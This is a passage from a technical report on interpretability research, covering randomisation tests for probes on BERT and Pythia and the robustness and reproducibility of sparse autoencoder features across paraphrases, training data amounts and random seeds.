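In the proposed test, the evaluator runs the whole explanation method on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and scores each result. The p-value is

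p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small number can give a significant result.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. With 100 randomised copies of BERT, it found:

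- *Sentiment of film reviews.* Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. At the usual threshold of 0.05, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at each layer.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers of the trained BERT were significantly better than the random networks.

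A third experiment used Pythia-160M's activations to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The randomised copies of the model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers explained more of the variance than the random ones, and the difference was significant by the final layers.

The test measures what the trained layers add, so a layer can contain the information and still give a non-significant result. A probe can often tell that "dog" is a noun from the word alone, and random layers preserve much of what identifies a word. The result therefore depends on what the evaluator randomises. Keeping the trained embeddings tests the later layers, while randomising everything tests the whole of training. The paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers, shuffling labels or using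 partly trained models.

The paper calls this kind of correction a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can pass. Suppose a network copies its input to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that uses only A reproduces every output, and so does one that uses only B. Comparing them with random networks can't settle which is right, but setting A or B by hand and checking the output shows that the network uses both. If a method's data fit several explanations equally well, two runs may produce different ones, which makes robustness a problem too.

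### Rewording the text

One way to test a feature's robustness is to paraphrase the text and check whether the feature stays active. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the probability that it stays active "feature sensitivity", although a high value indicates what this report calls robustness.

They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k features with the highest scores for each token. On GPT-2, they increased the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288 and raised k along with it. The probability that a feature stayed active fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features and from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. The increase in k caused the drop. When they varied the two settings separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the probability for rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the number of features made almost no difference.

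A larger k puts the cutoff in a more crowded part of the ranking. If k is 2 and the top three scores are 5, 2.01 and 2, a tiny change can swap the second and third features. In the experiments, 94.1% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Raising k also improved reconstruction, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would make rare features less robust. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps active features ranked above inactive ones with similar scores. This raised the robustness of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction.

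Some features should drop out when a text is paraphrased. For example, a feature for the word "papers" should not stay active if the paraphrase uses "documents" instead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain part of the gap between rare and common features. The crowding near the cutoff is better evidence of a fault in the method, because a small change in score can remove a feature there even if the model represents the text in almost the same way.

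### More data for the autoencoder

An autoencoder's features also depend on how much data it is trained on, even if the language model stays the same. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with a reference feature to maximize total similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. The table shows, for Gemma-2-2B, how often a feature had the same partner in both pairings, and how often the two also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

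| Autoencoder | Tokens | Same partner | Same partner and similar directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data than the features needed to do so. Interpretability scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in some settings they fell. Someone who checked only these scores could conclude that 5 million tokens were enough, even though almost none of the BatchTopK features closely matched the reference.

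Even when a feature has the same partner, the two can have unrelated labels. In one pair with moderately similar directions, the feature from the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens had a label about medical topics such as cancer, while its partner's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

The autoencoders may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, both features have the same index number, which would be very unlikely with different starting weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions stayed close to their starting points early in training, so shared starting weights could make features look more reproducible than they are.

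### New random seeds

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied the starting weights by training 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with the same data but different seeds. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

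This is much higher than the 29% for BatchTopK in the data experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Ghosh and colleagues also required similar encoder directions, and they used a different language model and autoencoders trained on different amounts of data.

The unstable features had less effect on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of features, removing stable ones did far more damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction, even though they removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for those features' lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones.

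Unstable features together occupy a region of the activation space that is similar from run to run, however, so they aren't simply noise. Each autoencoder divides that region differently. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a cosine above ⅔ with any in the other, so none would count as recurring, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

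This instability matters only for some uses. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses autoencoders to map a model's activations as a whole. Its results were nearly identical for autoencoders trained from three different sets of starting weights, although their individual features differed. An auditor who wants to monitor or switch off a particular feature can't rely on this overall agreement.

Features that recur across autoencoders may still not reflect the model. If two autoencoders have decoders frozen at the same random directions, every direction recurs, although neither decoder has learned anything about the model.
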